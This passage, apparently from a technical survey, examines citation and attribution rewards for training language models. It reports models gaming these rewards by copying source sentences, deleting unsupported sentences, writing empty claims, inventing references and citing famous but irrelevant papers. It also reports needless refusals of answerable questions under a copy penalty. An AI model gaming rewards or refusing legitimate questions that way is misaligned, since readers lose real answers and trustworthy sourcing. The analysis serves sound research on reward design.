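A model that sees only useful documents never has to reject one. A different team, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose among useful passages and *distractors*, which are passages on similar topics that don't help to answer the question. The questions came from the three datasets that ARENA used, so again a program could check the model's citations against a list of the necessary passages. The citation reward was

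$$5 \times \text{citation recall} - 2 \times \text{number of wrong citations}$$

where recall here means the share of the necessary passages that the model cited. A correct answer earned another 5, and there was a separate reward for correct formatting.

The penalty strongly discourages citing everything. With 2 necessary passages and 18 distractors, an answer that cites all twenty scores 5 − 36 = −31. When a question needs two passages, each right citation adds 2.5 points and each wrong one subtracts 2, so a citation raises the expected score if it is more than 44% likely to be right. When a question needs four, each right citation adds only 1.25 points, and the threshold rises to about 62%.

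The researchers trained versions of the model with different numbers of distractors, using about 5,000 questions each time, and tested every version with the full set of distractors. The table gives citation F1 (in percent), which here compares the cited passages with the necessary ones.

| Distractors during training | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.5 | 25.4 | 40.2 |
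| Full set throughout | 73.9 | 53.1 | 77.1 |
| Gradually more | 78.5 | 59.8 | 83.2 |
| At most one at first, then the full set | 81.6 | 64.5 | 76.4 |

All three kinds of training greatly improved the choice of citations. Including easier questions helped in nearly every case, probably because the model could learn how to cite before it had to sort through many candidates. The order hardly mattered. On MuSiQue, the gradual version had a citation F1 of 60.4% when shuffled and 59.8% in order. Every version compared included some distractors, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained without any would have performed.

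Much of the gain didn't depend on the citation reward. On MuSiQue, a model that started with easy questions and was rewarded only for formatting reached 42.2%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 39 points for the full reward. The answer and citation rewards together account for the other 22 points, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Distractors still caused errors after training. The best MuSiQue model had a citation F1 of 81.5% when given only the necessary passages, but 64.5% when distractors were included.

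However, the passages given to the model always included the necessary ones. It was never given a question for which every passage was on the right subject but none supported an answer, so that it should cite nothing. In that situation, the LLaMA-2 model attached irrelevant citations to answers from memory. Huang, Madala and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest training the model to call such questions unanswerable, as Trust-Align and Ground-GRPO do.

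### What users' votes reward

A reward model trained on people's choices also learns their preferences about how citations look. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a public website where users asked two anonymous chatbots with web search a question and chose the better answer. They fitted the votes with the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model, adding terms for features of the answers. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), but length had a larger coefficient (0.334).

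To find out whether support mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations and used a language model to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations classed as irrelevant included loosely related sources, connections that the model had made up, and claims that departed slightly from the page. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. The effect of citations that contradicted the claim wasn't significant. An answer that is ahead by one unit on the study's normalised scale wins about 57% of the time, whether the extra citations are supporting or irrelevant.

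A reward model trained on these votes would probably give an irrelevant citation nearly the same score as a supporting one. The language model has to search and read to find a supporting page, but almost any page on the subject can serve as an irrelevant citation. Reinforcement learning would then do little to teach the model to find supporting pages, and best-of-n sampling would tend to pick the answer with the most links.

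Miroyan and colleagues didn't train such a model, and they stress that their analysis is correlational, since a chatbot that writes better answers may also cite more. They also used a language model to label whether citations supported the claims. Hou and colleagues found that people comparing answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations, so people don't always prefer more. WebGPT and GopherCite both asked raters to judge the evidence before choosing an answer, which should weaken this effect, but only if the raters actually do it.

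### A test of whether fake citations are reward hacking

If evaluators reward citations without opening them, a model could score just as well by citing works that don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether this explains invented references. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

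The main comparison used twelve open models from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family starts with a *base* model, which has learned only to predict text. The developers then trained it to imitate good answers, gave it preference training, and trained it further for the final release, producing a new version at each stage. None of the models could search, so every reference came from memory.

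All twelve models answered 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. Each question came in four versions with different instructions, one of which asked for at least two citations. A program looked up the 40,840 citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search examined those the program hadn't confirmed. After a hand check found errors among the 8,860 citations the program had confirmed, Naboulsi had the language model examine 6,852 of those too.

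The clearest result came from changing only the instructions. Compared with prompts that gave no instruction about citations, prompts that asked for them raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation from 34.18% to 73.70% in models trained beyond the base stage, but lowered it from 9.04% to 0.77% in base models. The difference between the two changes is 47.8 percentage points.

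Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. About 45% of the later models' answers then contained invented citations, 28 percentage points lower than when the prompt requested citations, so length explains only part of the increase.

The low figures for base models don't mean that they are careful, since OLMo 2's base model included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version. Naboulsi later added three more models and found that one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the trained ones. When the prompt asked for sources, the share of its answers with invented citations rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The trained models still showed almost the same rise as before, from 35.16% to 74.91%.

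Naboulsi predicted that a model that invents references only because it can't remember real ones would do so about equally often for rarely cited works and for works that don't exist. If training had taught the model to look well sourced, Naboulsi expected invention to rise most steeply for rarely cited works. Invention for these works rose from 4.78% of answers in the base models to 56.66% in the final ones, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. The original set of models was too small to test the prediction reliably, with a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Using fifteen models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

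Most of the increase in invented citations also came before preference training, which counts against the simple explanation that rewards cause them. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after training by imitation, and about 17 times as high after both preference training and the final stage. Models trained on examples with references can learn to produce references without learning to check them.

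Naboulsi also tested whether a preference model that judged only surface features would favour the trained models. This small model was given only four features of each answer: the number of citations, their formatting, and the plausibility of their authors and venues. After training on Tülu 3's answers, the preference model preferred OLMo 2's final version to its base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 52%, which Naboulsi takes as evidence that the preference model was rewarding the number of citations.

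That last comparison is weak evidence about the effect of appearance. Of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, presumably because neither answer cited anything. Among the other 48, the judge chose the trained model's answer 38 times. The number of citations clearly mattered, but there were too few pairs to rule out an effect of plausible-looking names. No developer is known to have used this reward model.

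In a smaller experiment on Tülu 3 8B, a simple classifier used the model's internal activations to distinguish real from invented citations, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to recognise true and false statements in general did no better than chance on the same citations. Internal activations might therefore help to detect invented citations, but Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows which ones are fake.

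The figures are approximate. One person checked 150 citations by hand and found that 78% of those the checking process had labelled invented were in fact invented, and that the process had caught 78% of the invented citations. The language model's verdicts also became harsher partway through the study. The large differences between instructions are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

The study had a category for real sources that don't support their claims, but the language model assigning the categories never used it. Most citations that the databases confirmed as real were not checked further, so the count of zero isn't evidence that the models used real sources properly.

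Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to look any up will invent them. Distinguishing this explanation from reward hacking would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether that changes how often the models invent sources.

### Rewarding references that exist

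Naboulsi recommends checking that cited works exist. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student report for a Stanford course, built a reward on this check. The model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answered medical questions from memory and listed its references. A program searched for each one in two scholarly databases, CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

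where $N$ is the number of references and $k/|S|$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references received −1.

Goyal trained the model with GRPO on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. At the start, 85.5% of its references were invented. After 750 training steps, 76.7% were invented, and the number of verified references had risen from 168 to 287. By the end of training, the invented share had risen to 79.7%, an increase small enough to be chance. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters also performed best at step 750.

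The improvement is modest. Without this training, the 70-billion-parameter version of the model invented 68.5% of its references, so using a larger model helped more than the reward did. The results come from one set of test questions and a single training run for each setting.

Goyal included the −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but at these rates the −1 is too small to do that. An answer with a citation in every sentence scores above −1 only if more than a third of its references are real. The average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so the model would have scored higher by citing nothing. It still gave about seven references per answer, perhaps because it almost never sampled an answer without any, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples.

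A six-part audit found no other tricks, such as reusing the same references across questions or attaching several to one sentence. One of its more reassuring results is that answers with positive rewards averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 at step 750, when the overall average was similar. But these averages come from only three answers before training and four at step 750, about 2% of the 160 answers at each point.

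The database check may be less reliable than the report suggests. Goyal's program did not wrongly accept any of the 47 references it was tested on. But in Naboulsi's study, which used a different program, a person checked 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real and found only 12 correct.

An existence check also rewards the model for citing any real paper, even one that doesn't support the claim. A model that attached the same famous article to every sentence would earn the maximum reward of 1. Goyal's model didn't do this, but it moved towards well-known sources, and mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

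Goyal presents this as a consequence of rewarding existence instead of relevance. The example fits that explanation poorly, because it comes from the question on which the reward fell most during training, so citing famous papers didn't raise the reward there. The wider shift towards famous sources is consistent with the explanation, since a model is more likely to remember their details correctly. But none of the six parts of the audit measured relevance, so it isn't clear how many of the 287 verified references were relevant to the claims they were attached to.

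## Copying the source and avoiding claims it does not state

A model that answers from retrieved passages can easily earn an attribution reward by copying a sentence from a passage and citing that passage. The source exists, is on the right subject, and supports the claim because the wording is identical. The reader gets a correct citation, but the model has done little more than a search engine does when it shows an extract.

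A reward that compares claims with passages also penalizes claims that no passage states, even if they are true and the reader needs them.

### Why copying pays

The answer about American independence earned 0.6 under Huang and colleagues' reward. If the model adds a fourth sentence, copied word for word from one of the passages and correctly cited, it gets 0.2 for a supported sentence and 0.2 for a relevant citation, raising the total to 1.0. The sentence could be about the soldiers' uniforms, and the model needn't have understood it. Huang and colleagues noted that their trained model's answers had become more extractive, meaning closer to the wording of the passages.

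Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much safer a copied sentence is. Their models are given a question and one to five passages, and answer in several sentences. An entailment model estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence, and the reward is the share of sentences for which that probability is at least 0.5. The prompt forbids citation markers, so the entailment model checks every sentence against all the passages. The reward is therefore close to citation recall for a model that cites every passage.

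A program detects copying by finding runs of five consecutive words that occur in both the answer and the passages. The *copy share* of a text is the proportion of its words inside such runs. A sentence counts as copied if its copy share is at least half, and Pham and colleagues call all other sentences *authored*. Suppose a passage reads "The town pool is 25 metres long and opens at seven." The sentence "The town pool is 25 metres long, so it suits beginners" counts as copied because its copy share is 7 words in 11. "The pool measures 25 metres and opens at seven" counts as authored because it shares no run of five words with the passage, although it adds no information.

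Before any training, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from four open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama 8B and Llama 3B. Depending on the model and dataset, authored sentences were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones were unsupported. In a separate set of 131,087 sentences, human labellers found errors in 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. So the entailment model is mostly correct when it accepts copied sentences, and a more accurate one would still reward copying.

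If $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and authored sentences that have support, and $\rho$ is the share of the answer's sentences that are copied, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Based on the ASQA figures for Qwen3.5-9B, an answer of only authored sentences would score 0.847 on average, and one of only copied sentences would score 0.958. Best-of-n selection, which picked the highest-scoring of the eight answers, also raised the copy share for every model and dataset.

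Pham and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang that had found the same pattern in generative search engines, which write an answer with citations instead of a list of links. More precise citations were correlated with more copying from the sources and with answers that people found less useful. The correlation doesn't show that copying made the answers less useful, but it does suggest that citation scores and usefulness can move in opposite directions.

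### What training on support did

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with the share of supported sentences as the reward, using 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from retrieved passages. The table gives results on ASQA, in percent except for the number of words. An "empty" sentence is an authored sentence that the entailment model accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answers.

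| Training | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reward | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 87.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 92.3 | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 92.0 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 55.7 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 94.6 | 41.8 |

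GRPO without a penalty nearly doubled the copy share, although the prompt told the model to answer in its own words. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The answers also shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward is an average over an answer's sentences, so a model can raise it by deleting an unsupported one. If two of an answer's four sentences are supported, cutting one of the others lifts the reward from 0.5 to about 0.67. The model's answers contained far fewer of the reference answers, but the drop can't be attributed to copying alone, because a 14-word answer has little room for them.

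DPO, which trained on pairs of answers ranked by the same reward, also increased copying. When the two answers in each pair had copied almost equally, copying still increased, but by less (44.9%).

A model can also exploit this reward without copying. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO and no penalty, almost stopped copying and instead wrote sentences such as "A film was made." It reached a reward of 99.8% but gave only 0.5% of the reference answers.

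### What the penalties broke

The KL penalty seems to work in the table, since the copy share stayed at 39%, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, which the researchers kept out of training, the 9-billion and 4-billion Qwen models declined 44% to 76% of the questions, up from 4% to 8% before training. The Llama models didn't start refusing, but they copied more than before on all five test datasets despite the penalty. The penalty limits how much the model's behaviour can change overall and has no term for copying, so the model can still move towards whichever exploit requires the smallest change.

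The *copy penalty* subtracts an amount from the reward in proportion to the answer's copy share. Pham and colleagues set its size for each model so that, on average, a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. For Qwen3.5-9B, an answer copied in full loses 0.071. The penalty cut the copy share to 11.8%, but the model declined almost two thirds of the ASQA questions and 95% of the ELI5 questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" contains no copied words, so it avoids the penalty. The average reward stayed at 92%, so the entailment model must have classified most of these refusals as supported.

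Refusing is right when the passages lack the answer, but according to a judge model, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were on questions that the passages answered fully or in part. For example, when asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages didn't contain it, although one stated that California doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery.

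The copy penalty harmed the Llama models less. They refused only a little more often than before and wrote more supported sentences of their own, but their answers were shorter and contained fewer of the reference answers on ASQA.

The researchers didn't test other strengths for either penalty. They argue, plausibly, that a stronger KL penalty would only reduce both the exploit and the legitimate gain, and that a stronger copy penalty would push the model further from the passages.

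### Copied and authored sentences under GRPO

GRPO gives each answer a single score, which applies to every sentence in it. Suppose a group has two answers, each with three sentences. The first has two authored sentences and one copied sentence, all supported, so its reward is 1. The second has two supported authored sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is ⅔. GRPO's formula converts these rewards to scores of 1 and −1, so training makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely.

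Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in the answers they had sampled before training. They excluded empty sentences from the count of supported authored sentences.

| Kind of sentence | Made more likely | Made less likely | Unchanged | More likely, among those changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Authored and supported | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
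| Empty | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

The researchers emphasise the last column, where copied sentences (72.0%) do nearly as well as supported authored ones (75.5%). That comparison leaves out sentences that score zero because their answer's reward equals the group's average, and half of the copied sentences are among them. Across all sentences, GRPO makes 36% of the copied ones and 50% of the supported authored ones more likely, which is a larger difference.

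Training increases copying, although copied sentences do no better than supported authored ones in either column. The table's last row probably explains why. When a model starts to write its own sentence, it can't be sure that the sentence will be supported, so copying is safer. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changes, the probability rises for about 61% of authored sentences, taking all three kinds together, and for 72% of copied ones.

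### Credit for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' alternative, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the entailment model accepts it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise, it earns

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

where $p$ is the entailment model's probability that the passages support it. At $p = 0.5$ the credit is 0, at 0.75 it is about 0.58, and at 1 it is 1. ASC then standardises these credits across all the sentences in the group's eight answers, in the way that GRPO standardises answers.

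Suppose the entailment model gives every supported sentence in the group of two answers a probability of 1. The four supported authored sentences then earn 1, and the copied and unsupported ones earn 0. The average is ⅔, so the four good sentences score about 0.71 and the other two about −1.41. Neighbouring sentences no longer raise the copied sentence's score or lower the scores of the good sentences in the second answer. A sentence that fails one of the three tests always gets the lowest score in its group, and that score can never make it more likely.

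The next table gives Qwen3.5-9B's results averaged over five datasets, three of which the model hadn't trained on. A judge model from a different family identified unsupported authored sentences, and another entailment model counted the supported ones. "Sentence reward" scores every sentence for support, as ASC does, but doesn't test for copying or emptiness.

| Training | Authored sentences without support | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
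|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across the twenty combinations of four models and five datasets, ASC reduced the share of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. The ASC-trained model copied less than the untrained model in every combination. Removing the copy test raised the copy share of Qwen3.5-9B from 22% to 33%.

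ASC doesn't always produce the fewest errors. On both Llama models, the sentence reward left slightly fewer authored sentences unsupported than ASC did (10.7% against 10.9%, and 14.7% against 16.1%), while copying about twice as much. Pham and colleagues exclude a method's result from their ranking if its rate of copying, refusing or writing empty sentences is more than three percentage points above the untrained model's. Under that rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations, but with a threshold of ten points it has the lowest in 8. ASC also writes more supported sentences of its own, a result that doesn't depend on the threshold.

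Human evaluation confirmed part of this. On 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer found 24.8% of ASC's authored sentences unsupported, against 33.2% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared 75 pairs of whole answers, preferring ASC's in 22 and the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties. Two judge models rated ASC's answers no different in quality from the untrained models', but better than those from models trained with the KL or copy penalty.

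The copy test only compares words. Before ASC training, Qwen3.5-9B answered a question about what Linux is by describing it as "very much like UNIX" and "increasingly popular over the last several years". After training, it wrote "very similar to UNIX" and "gained significant popularity over the last several years". Both sentences have 21 words. The first counts as copied because eleven of its words are in five-word runs from the passage, while the second has ten such words and counts as authored. ASC would give the first sentence no credit, and would give the second full credit if the entailment model gives high confidence that the passage supports it.

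This example may be unusual. Across all the answers, 9.2% of the ASC models' authored sentences fell just below the threshold, compared with 11.3% for the untrained models, so training didn't teach the models to write sentences in that range. But an authored sentence can be a light rewording, and the figures on authored sentences don't show how much the models combined or explained what they read.

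ASC also encourages models to answer when they should refuse. On questions where the untrained model had rightly refused because the passages lacked the answer, the models trained with ASC usually answered anyway, and the judge model mostly preferred the refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for proper refusals. They acknowledge that some uses call for verbatim quotation, where an ordinary reward for support is enough. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about termination, for example, may well want the clause itself.

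### Copying inside the reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer also copy from the input in that reasoning. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven such models arithmetic problems hidden in long texts and measured the share of three-token runs in the reasoning that also occurred in the input. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the share ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, and it rose with input length for all seven models.

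In one case from another test, a model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. It copied the list into its reasoning until it ran out of its 16,384 tokens, and never answered. On the longest arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 55–64% when fewer than 40% of the ten-token sequences it wrote were copied from the input, and fell to 11% and then to zero as copying increased.

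Correct attempts tended to copy from the parts of the input that the problem required. Fang and colleagues therefore built a reward, GEAR, that distinguishes between the necessary text and the rest:

$$R = R_0 + 0.1 \times \text{overlap with key evidence} - 0.3 \times \text{overlap with distractors}$$

$R_0$ is again the outcome reward, and the overlaps are shares of three-token runs. A right answer whose reasoning overlaps 30% with the key evidence and 40% with the distractors earns 1 + 0.03 − 0.12 = 0.91. The method needs training questions with the key evidence marked. For ordinary documents, the researchers had a language model write questions about a few chosen chunks, so they knew in advance where the evidence was.

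Three Qwen3.5 models were trained with a method closely related to GRPO. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, in percent, on four or five benchmarks.

| Training | Inputs up to 32,000 tokens | Inputs up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Outcome reward only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Outcome reward and key evidence | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| GEAR | 81.3 | 74.8 |

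Rewarding overlap with the key evidence, without the penalty, did worse than the outcome reward alone. A model can get the overlap reward by copying the whole input, which includes the key evidence. On one benchmark, adding this reward lengthened the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, though the proportion of copied text hardly changed (35.7% to 36.6%). With the penalty, the proportion of copied text fell to 27.0% and the reasoning shortened to 2,066 tokens. The penalty by itself also hurt the 9-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.0% on the shorter inputs.

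This fault differs from the one that Pham and colleagues studied. GEAR scores the reasoning rather than the answer, and it does not check whether claims have support. The copying it addresses was there before any training with an attribution reward, and it does harm by making the model run out of room or lose track of the problem. The remedies for the two faults also conflict, since a sentence copied from the right passage adds to GEAR's reward but earns nothing under ASC. Both are reasonable, because copying a relevant number into the working can help to solve a problem, while an answer made up of the source's sentences leaves the reader to do the work. GEAR's results are still a warning for attribution rewards, because they show that rewarding closeness to the right text without limit can make a model worse at its task.

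### Claims that no passage states

The GopherCite paper gives the claim that no US president has been an AI researcher as an example of a true claim that is hard to support with a quotation. A careful person could verify it from the presidents' biographies, but no biography is likely to mention that its subject did *not* work on AI. The evidence is that dozens of texts don't mention any AI research, and GopherCite could attach only one continuous quotation to an answer. An entailment model has the same difficulty because it checks whether something in the cited passages implies the claim.

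A claim like "no president has been an AI researcher" is easy to support if a web page states it. Whether a negative fact earns the reward therefore depends on whether someone has written it down, and people mostly deny things that others have claimed.

Statistics have a similar problem. The claim that three of a town's five libraries open on Sundays depends on five pages, one with each library's opening hours. ALCE allows up to three citations per sentence, so the sentence can't cite all five. Under that limit, a model does better to name one library that opens on Sundays and cite its page, even if the user asked how many do.

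Common knowledge is the easiest case for people to judge, and WebGPT's graders could accept it without a reference. Huang and colleagues' reward has no such exception, so a sentence like "Ticket queues are longer in the school holidays" loses 0.2 without a citation, the same as an invented claim would. ASC has no exception either, and an authored sentence that no passage supports gets the lowest score in its group whether it is false, true or obvious. Explanations need common-knowledge sentences to connect facts, and a model that learns to leave them out will write something closer to a list of extracts.

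None of the training experiments described so far counted negative claims, statistics or common knowledge before and after, so it is hard to say how much the training suppresses such claims.

### Conclusions drawn from several passages

ALCE's recall test checks a claim against all its cited passages together, so a conclusion can be supported by two or three passages combined. But models often fail to cite all of them. Buchmann and Gurevych examined the citations on correct answers from models that had been prompted to cite but not trained to do so. When an answer depended on a chain of facts, models usually cited the document that contained the answer but often missed the documents earlier in the chain. When a correct answer required two to four passages, Llama-3.1-8B cited 54% of the necessary ones and Qwen3-32B cited 76%.

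Differences in wording between the answer and the source don't fully explain the missing citations. On yes-or-no questions, where the answer never appears in the passage, nearly all models above three billion parameters cited the right passage almost every time. Most models also cited more completely on questions about the time between two events, where no document states the answer, than on questions that require a chain of facts. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer word for word, models are biased towards citing only that document.

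Under Huang and colleagues' reward, the correct answer "28 March 2004" loses 0.2 for an unsupported sentence and another 0.2 for the citation if it cites only the second document. If it cites both documents, it earns 0.6, more than a copied sentence with one citation. So if the check for support were perfect, the reward would train models to cite every document a conclusion depends on, and it would favor drawing the conclusion over copying.

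But the check isn't perfect, and Buchmann and Gurevych note that the accuracy of automatic citation evaluators can fall to about 50% in complex cases. If the entailment model rejects a correct conclusion drawn from two passages, the language model loses 0.6. If such a conclusion has an even chance of being accepted, its average reward is zero, while copying one sentence from one passage almost always earns 0.4. The entailment model would have to accept these conclusions more than 83% of the time for them to earn more than copying. The language model can write both sentences when there is room, but Huang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, so it may have to choose between them.

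### Citing the model's own knowledge

One way to avoid penalising true claims that no passage states is to let the model cite its own memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format called RAEL, in which a model can give two kinds of reference. An external reference is a verbatim extract from a retrieved document, and an internal reference is a statement from the model's memory with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

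One of their examples asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document says the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't mention the capital. The model first reviews the documents and its own knowledge. It then quotes the document as reference 1 and gives "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam" as reference 2, with a confidence of 0.8. The answer, Amsterdam, cites both. A reader can check the first reference and can see that the second comes from the model's memory.

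The researchers sampled statements from the target model's memory and set the correct confidence to the share that contained the right answer, so eight out of ten gives a confidence of 0.8. GPT-4o then wrote responses in the RAEL format, and a program discarded those with wrong answers or unsupported citations. The target model trained on the best of the rest, without reinforcement learning. The loss gave extra weight to the references, confidence scores and citation markers, which take up few tokens and might otherwise have little influence.

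The table compares the trained Llama-3.1-8B with two methods that use only one kind of source, by the percentage of correct answers.

| Where the answer can be found | FRONT (documents only) | Recitation (memory only) | Trained on RAEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and memory | 72.1 | 61.4 | 75.9 |
| Documents only | 64.3 | 1.0 | 69.1 |
| Memory only | 48.6 | 61.5 | 62.2 |

The RAEL model did best in all three situations, though it barely beat plain recitation when the documents didn't help. Its stated confidence differed by about 0.11 on average from how often the internal references were fully correct, compared with 0.23 to 0.30 for recitation.

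Its internal references also supported the sentences citing them more often than its external references did (86% versus 68% in the first situation). But the model writes its internal references itself and can word them to fit the claim, so this support shows only that the two statements agree. An attribution reward that counted such support would be very easy to earn, and the confidence score would be the only check on the model. Shen and colleagues didn't train with such a reward, so it isn't known whether the model would still report its confidence honestly under one.

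Models also labelled content from the documents as memory. Shen and colleagues checked how often a model's internal references contained answers found in the documents that the model couldn't give from memory. With prompting alone, 14.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's internal references did, presumably because the model had reworded a document. The researchers call this plagiarism, but chose not to penalise it because a good rewording may help the reader more than the original. Training reduced the share to 5.4%, but for the 70-billion-parameter model it fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%.

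## Citations added after the answer is decided

A citation can pass every check for support and still give the wrong impression of where a claim came from. One model might remember that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then look for a page that agrees, while another takes the name from the page. Both can give the same answer and citation. The first model's citation is post-hoc, meaning that the model found it for a claim it had already settled on without using the source.

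An attribution reward is the same whether the model drew its answer from the source or added the citation afterwards, because the reward depends only on the finished claim and the cited text. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well the cited snippets support it. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another system for training research agents, receives the question, the statement and the snippet. Neither judge is shown how the model arrived at the statement. Huang and colleagues' reward would give both Canberra answers 0.4. A model that answered from memory and left the citation out would lose 0.2, so the reward favours finding a matching source afterwards.

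### What the order of writing allows

GopherCite writes its answer before its quotation, so a developer can supply a claim and have the model continue with the evidence. Menick and colleagues list this as a practical benefit. The model produces the quotation in the same way whether the claim came from the documents, its memory or the developer. The paper's method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence is the reason the model made the claim, a problem the paper leaves to complementary work.

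Collecting quotations before writing an answer doesn't guarantee that they shaped it, since WebGPT could search for pages that confirm what it would have written anyway. To find out whether a source affected the answer, researchers have to change the sources and see whether the answer changes.

### Wallat and colleagues' test

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* if the cited document is among those the system retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim. Most evaluations check only for support. Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that matches its answer.

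Their definition implies that if adding irrelevant text to the input doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change the citations either. They could test this.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model received 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Following Cohere's standard procedure, it predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, wrote an answer without citations, and then wrote one with citations.

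The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for and added it to the end of another passage. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model answered again, it cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

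| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Altered passage cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out cases where the phrase didn't reappear, since the citations for two different statements can't be compared. In the worst of three conditions, the model cited 57% of the altered passages, or 39% if the excluded cases are counted as passes. The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are post-hoc.

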